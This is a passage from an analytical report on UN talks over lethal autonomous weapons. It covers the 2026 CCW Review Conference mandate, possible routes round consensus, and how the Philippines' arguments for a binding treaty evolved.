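| Stopping the weapon | Operators must be able to deactivate it or abort its operation | Timely deactivation and/or self-destruction | Deactivation where feasible |
| Separate ban on targeting people | No | No | No |

France and Spain said that the report preserved the two-tier approach, while Cuba said that the report did not reflect it. The International Committee of the Red Cross took a view closer to Cuba's. In a working paper summarised by 日本時事新聞, it said that the group had failed to agree on the content of prohibitions and restrictions and had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law. If so, the agreed text has a prohibited tier, but that tier prohibits only what is already illegal.

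The United States and the United Kingdom also made one small concession. In 2023 they objected to a requirement that people be able to interrupt a weapon "where feasible". In 2026 they let a similar measure through, although the elements are not binding.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference still had to decide what to do with the elements. On 23 October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible for the subject, proposed negotiations on a protocol, with a draft due in 2028. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) notes that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had already suggested a draft in 2027. Panama had sponsored Protocol VI, and Peru had belonged to the group behind it.

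On 29 October 2026, the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the convention's parties to "advance to negotiations" on an instrument covering these weapons, Løvold reports. A year earlier, the General Assembly had only asked the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". Only Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the 2026 resolution, and China abstained.

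On 4 November, the United States set out its alternative, a non-binding instrument that states could update as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, that each state should choose its own forms of human control, and that the expert group should remain a forum for discussion.

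The conference opened on 16 November and went badly from the first morning. Russia blocked the agenda, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), and the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. By mid-week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The talks overran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November.

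Løvold reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate". The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the conference president, Ambassador Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told AFP only that "some countries" had objected to it. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to Israel and the United States as well as Russia. The final document does not identify the objectors. The parties settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", again without prejudging its nature.

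| Mandate | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schialer's proposal | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Seven states' proposal | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| US proposal | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument whose legal status is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

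The adopted mandate goes further than the 2023 mandate because the group must now write the instrument itself. In 2021 the United States had resisted even the word "instrument". The conference also endorsed the September elements, so the group has an agreed text to build on when it meets from 1 to 5 March 2027.

Under the new mandate, the group must examine whether humanitarian law needs further development and recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether states should adopt it as a "binding protocol". But the group makes its recommendations by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block them too. The Red Cross called the conference a missed opportunity. Thöni was more hopeful, saying the next two years should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows states to regulate.

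### Ways round consensus

One route is Article 8 of the convention, which lets a state send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a new protocol. The Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views and, if a majority (now 65 parties) agrees, convenes a negotiating conference open to every state. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) recommended this route in August as a fallback if the Review Conference failed to agree on a mandate, and in September Panama suggested exploring it.

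The 70 parties that favour negotiations are formally enough to start them, but some might hesitate to do so over the objections of military powers. France, for instance, told the preparatory meeting that it could support a negotiating mandate but would work for one that everybody accepted. Article 8 may also only postpone the veto. A conference called under it adopts protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and states adopted the convention by consensus in 1980. Opponents who attended could argue that a new protocol also needed consensus.

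The General Assembly decides by vote, so a majority there could open negotiations or adopt a finished treaty. In 2013, it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by a large majority after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at a UN conference. The resolution that received 163 votes in October 2026 is not an equivalent mandate, because it sent the matter back to the CCW. Some states that want negotiations also want to keep them in the CCW. South Africa, which asked for a clear negotiating mandate, warned in September against moving the subject to other forums.

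A group of willing states could also convene a treaty conference outside the UN, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. In 2023, Acheson urged states to leave the CCW, arguing that most disarmament treaties came from governments concerned about humanitarian harm, working with campaigners and the Red Cross, and that those treaties later affected how weapons were developed and used. At the preparatory meeting, Singapore made the opposing case that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states most capable of developing and operating autonomous weapons stayed out.

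This objection is serious, but it also applies to a protocol that the CCW adopts by consensus, since no state has to accept it. The ban on blinding lasers, for example, had 111 parties in May 2026, 17 fewer than the convention. A CCW negotiation would give the military powers a part in writing the rules, and perhaps a reason to accept them, but Russia and the United States could still decline to join.

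## What has the Philippines argued, and has its position held?

The Philippines asked for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons every year from 2022 to 2026, but it gradually stopped promoting its own draft. It still mentioned draft Protocol VI in March 2025, but not in its statement on conventional weapons at the General Assembly that October, or when it set out its hopes for the Review Conference in September 2026. Its reasons for wanting a treaty have changed much less.

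### Human dignity

Garcia's objection to "reducing humans to mere data sets", from July 2022, became the standard Philippine argument. The government repeated it almost word for word in the Department of Foreign Affairs' *Philippine Statement for the High-Level Segment*, a speech to a conference in Costa Rica in February 2023, and in its written views for the UN Secretary-General's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). There, it said its premise "transcends legal considerations" because human dignity is inviolable.

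On this view, using a weapon could fully comply with humanitarian law and still be wrong. Even if a loitering munition could tell soldiers from farmers more reliably than any infantryman, a soldier it killed would still have died because his outline matched a stored profile.

The argument's main strength is that better technology cannot overcome it. It is less clear how far the argument extends. A gunner who shells a map coordinate doesn't consider each person there either, and an operator with 30 seconds to veto an attack may see little more than the machine does. Because the objection is about people, it also supports banning weapons that target people, which the 2022 draft does not do. Sri Lanka and Palestine asked for such a ban in September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting, but the Philippines did not.

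Some delegations were uncomfortable discussing ethics. In a March 2023 statement to the expert group, the Philippine delegate Jonelle Domingo replied that ethical judgements already lay behind many of the measures in every proposal (Philippine Mission in Geneva, *Agenda Item 5, Topic 6*, 2023). He pointed to the European Commission's plan for regulating artificial intelligence, which would ban some uses, such as social scoring by governments, as unacceptable risks. Domingo argued that this ban rested on shared ethical norms and not on any specific legal provision. The example shows that lawmakers can ban a technology on ethical grounds, but it has limited relevance to weapons because the Commission's proposal excluded AI made only for military purposes.

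Carlos Sorreta, Garcia's successor in Geneva, made a different argument in March 2025, at a panel on children in armed conflict. The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Philippines Pushes for Rights-Based Governance Regime on New and Emerging Technologies* (2025) quotes him as saying that machines cannot "judge, empathize and understand context" and so should not decide matters affecting the right to life. This argument depends partly on what machines can do, so unlike the argument from dignity, it could weaken as they improve.

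### Accountability and armed groups

The draft's sponsors wrote in 2024 that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use force, because nobody can transfer it to a machine. In its own submission, the Philippines added that people must be able to explain afterwards how a weapon worked, well enough to assign responsibility. If a munition hits a tractor, for example, investigators need to be able to tell whether the commander chose the wrong valley, the manufacturer trained the software badly, or the software did something nobody could have foreseen.

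Canada, which doubts that a treaty is needed, wrote in the same UN Secretary-General's report that commanders answer for all force used under their command, whether by a subordinate or a machine. This makes the commander responsible in principle, but a court may still not convict, since war crimes generally require intent or knowledge and the commander may have had no reason to expect the weapon's mistake. A duty to keep weapons explainable would help with this problem. Canada also conceded that removing people from part of a weapon's life cycle would make responsibility "difficult to trace", so it and the Philippines disagree more about the need for a treaty than about accountability.

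The Philippines' concern about armed groups comes from experience at home. In October 2022, while discussing landmines and improvised explosives in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, it condemned violations by the New People's Army, a communist insurgent group. Its 2024 submission listed armed groups acquiring autonomous weapons among the threats that a new protocol should address.

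The risk of terrorists getting such weapons is a weaker argument for a treaty than the others. Domingo himself noted in 2023 that the competing proposals, including the voluntary ones, more or less agreed on that risk. A protocol binds states, so it could limit what armed groups get only through rules on what states make and sell and how they guard it. The 2024 submission suggested a more direct approach, in which countries with export controls would agree on a working definition and consider controlling target-recognition software. They could do that without a treaty, although software is much easier to copy and smuggle than a missile.

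Philippine officials did not build their case on the risk of an arms race that favours the great powers, though a country with a small navy and a large rival might also be expected to raise it. Enrique Manalo, then foreign secretary, came closest in December 2023 when he spoke of "the threat of large-scale automated warfare", but he didn't say who would gain from it. In the 2024 report it was China that warned of a new arms race and opposed using these weapons to pursue "absolute military superiority and hegemony". Such a race might not favour the great powers, since cheap autonomous drones might help a weak state hold off a strong one.

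### Why the rules should be binding

At the Costa Rica conference, the Philippines called binding rules "the most enduring method of future-proofing" the governance of these weapons. It would accept voluntary norms "only to the extent that they help bring us closer" to a binding framework.

The Philippines had sounded more open to voluntary measures the previous summer. Domingo said in the Philippine Mission in Geneva's *Philippines, like-minded states propose draft treaty on autonomous weapon systems* (2022) that they could accompany a protocol, "possibly in an annex". In March 2023 he explained that, for risk reduction, the treaty could contain a general duty to reduce risks, and governments could work out the details through national practice and regular exchanges. He said that Article 5 of the draft was compatible with Articles 25 to 29 of the US-led paper of good practices, which could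 supply some of those details. He also wanted that year's outcome to stay open to both binding and non-binding options, so that every delegation could accept it.

These statements are consistent if voluntary rules are a supplement or a first step. The claim that binding rules last longer is mostly right, because a treaty still binds a state after its government changes, while a new government can quietly drop a political commitment. But states can also leave treaties. In October 2025 the Philippines said it deeply regretted that some states had withdrawn from the conventions on cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines.

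### From one draft to any binding treaty

| Date | Occasion | What the Philippines asked for | Draft Protocol VI mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Expert group | Negotiation of a binding protocol | Yes |
| October 2022 | First Committee | Negotiations on the draft itself | Yes |
| February 2023 | Costa Rica conference | Binding rules, with voluntary ones as a step towards them | Yes |
| March 2023 | Expert group | A ban based on meaningful human control | Yes |
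| December 2023 | Manila meeting | A treaty by 2026 | Yes |
| May 2024 | Submissions to the Secretary-General | A new protocol to the CCW | Only in the joint submission |
| March 2025 | Panel in Geneva | A binding instrument based on meaningful human control | Yes, in the press release |
| October 2025 | First Committee | A "universally applicable" binding instrument | No |
| September 2026 | CCW preparatory meeting | A mandate to negotiate a binding instrument | No |

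The draft had support from the top of the government. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. raised the subject at the General Assembly in September 2022, two months after the draft was submitted. He called for governance structures to prevent "the weaponization of unmanned weapon systems", according to BusinessWorld's *Philippines bats for rules on ethical use of autonomous weapon systems*. The Philippine Mission to the UN's *Thematic Debate Cluster 4* (2022), which Ambassador Ariel Peñaranda delivered that October, describes the president as asking for legal rules against "the weaponization of artificial intelligence".

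Taken literally, such rules would ban far more than the draft would, including using AI to help aim artillery. Philippine diplomats never asked for a ban that broad. Domingo said in 2023 that AI was useful for reconnaissance and navigation, and in 2024 the government also accepted its use in combat management systems and precision guidance, under voluntary norms. Peñaranda used the president's appeal to support a narrower request for the parties to start negotiating on the draft protocol.

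In December 2023 the Philippines held a two-day regional meeting on autonomous weapons, the Manila Meeting on Indo-Pacific Perspectives. It drew 24 states from the region, five observer states and 16 international civil society organisations, according to *Philippines Calls for Indo-Pacific Voices to Address Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Risks*, a 2023 notice from the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs. The Department of Foreign Affairs organised the meeting with the defence department and Nonviolence International Southeast Asia, which produced the 2021 primer. One panel covered the technology, another covered law and ethics, and the last compared possible responses, including the draft protocol.

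In *Welcome Remarks*, Manalo told the guests that the goal was "not to speak in one voice". He hoped the meeting would help each government prepare its views for the Secretary-General's report. He also called negotiations on the draft a viable way to reach a treaty by 2026, the Secretary-General's target. He ended by asking the guests to support the Philippine candidacy for a Security Council seat in 2027–2028, so the meeting also served the country's wider diplomacy.

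The Manila meeting influenced the Philippines' own 2024 submission. At the meeting, representatives of Pacific island states objected to the view that autonomous submarine warfare is relatively acceptable because few civilians are underwater. They said that damage to marine life directly affects their livelihoods, and the Philippines repeated the point in its submission.

That submission also reworded parts of the draft. Its description of an autonomous weapon leaves out the awkward phrase "without human intervention". The submission lists the two grounds for a ban as separate items and drops the "and" that joined them in 2022. No "or" replaces it, but a reader would now naturally take each ground as sufficient. The submission returns to the Roadmap's test of whether a weapon's use "cannot comply" with humanitarian law.

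In November 2024 the Philippines spoke on autonomous weapons at the annual meeting of CCW parties, and again in the general debate. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2024) lists the speakers but not what they said, so this is evidence only of continued interest.

The clearest change in wording came in October 2025. In the Philippine Mission to the UN's *Thematic Debate on Cluster III* (2025), the diplomat Paolo Marco Mapula supported the expert group's work and said it must lead to a binding instrument that respects "human judgment, and human responsibility". He did not use the term "meaningful human control", which the foreign ministry had called a "cardinal concept" seven months earlier. The omission is weak evidence of a change in position, because autonomous weapons took up only one paragraph of a general statement on conventional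 weapons, and the expert group was by then working on a text that used "judgement and control" instead.

### The joint papers and the 2026 meetings

By late 2025, most of the states that had backed the revised draft were prepared to negotiate on the chair's rolling text instead. The Philippines did not join Brazil's September 2025 statement saying so, or the November follow-up that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted on behalf of 44 states. Those 44 included twelve of the fourteen sponsors of the 2023 revision, as well as Chile and the Dominican Republic, which had supported it later. Thailand, an observer, was the only Southeast Asian state among them.

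The paper doesn't explain why any state is missing from its list of supporters, and a state's absence doesn't show that it opposed the paper. Mapula had endorsed the expert group's work five weeks earlier. Supporting the paper was a more specific commitment, because it meant agreeing that the rolling text was already a sufficient basis for negotiations.

The Philippines may also have become less active in the talks. Automated Decision Research's list of countries that spoke five times or more at the expert group's March 2026 session includes Colombia and Panama, two other sponsors of the revision, but not the Philippines. Speaking less often does not necessarily mean that a country's position has weakened.

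The Philippines' own statement from September 2026 is better evidence of its policy than any of these lists. Days after the expert group adopted its shortened elements, the Philippine delegate told the preparatory meeting that a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument was "the necessary next step". In one respect this went further than the November paper, which did not ask for a binding instrument. Panama asked for a sixth protocol by name at the same meeting, but the Philippine delegate did not.

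In October 2026, five states voted against the General Assembly committee's resolution urging negotiations. The Philippines was not one of them, though it may have abstained.

### Drones, China and the US alliance

The Philippines is asking for limits on weapons that it might want for its own defence. China claims most of the South China Sea, including waters where an international tribunal upheld Philippine rights in 2016. Chinese coast guard ships have since rammed Philippine vessels and fired water cannon at them. The Philippines' main protection is a 1951 mutual defence treaty with the United States, which opposes binding rules on autonomous weapons. In August 2026 the Philippines announced an expansion of its military drones.

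The Philippines has disagreed with Washington in public despite their alliance. The alliance would also be a poor explanation for the Philippines' absence from the November paper, because France, Germany, Norway and Thailand are US treaty allies too, and all four joined.

The Philippines can buy drones without contradicting the draft. An unarmed drone that patrols a shoal, recognises a ship and sends its picture to an officer is not a weapon. An armed drone that fires only when a pilot decides would not be banned, but the duty of human control would still apply. The draft is not in force, so a purchase that broke its rules would embarrass the Philippines but would not be illegal under it.

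In a war at sea, the threat of jamming would tempt a navy to buy armed drones that can keep operating and choose targets on their own. The draft would probably forbid such drones. Combat management software could create a less obvious problem if it ranks dozens of targets and an officer approves each one in a second or two. The officer would formally be in charge but have little influence on the result. Several states warned in the UN Secretary-General's report that such "nominal human input" was not enough.

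The government's position on air defence has already moved away from the 2022 draft. In May 2024, the Philippines wrote that automatic anti-aircraft and missile defence systems are not lethal autonomous weapons, because they engage only hostile aircraft and projectiles that are already approaching. It argued that such systems "respond to – and do not instigate – armed conflict". The draft has no such exception, so these systems would have to be under meaningful human control unless they are too old to count as "emerging" technology.

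An exception has a good practical case, since a crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. But it should not depend on who started the fighting, because humanitarian law binds both sides equally, and the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence "whether in offence or in defence". Defensive systems can also kill the wrong people. In March 2003 a US Patriot battery in Kuwait misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. An exception limited to missiles and other uncrewed targets would avoid much of this difficulty, but the Philippine wording also covers aircraft with people on board.
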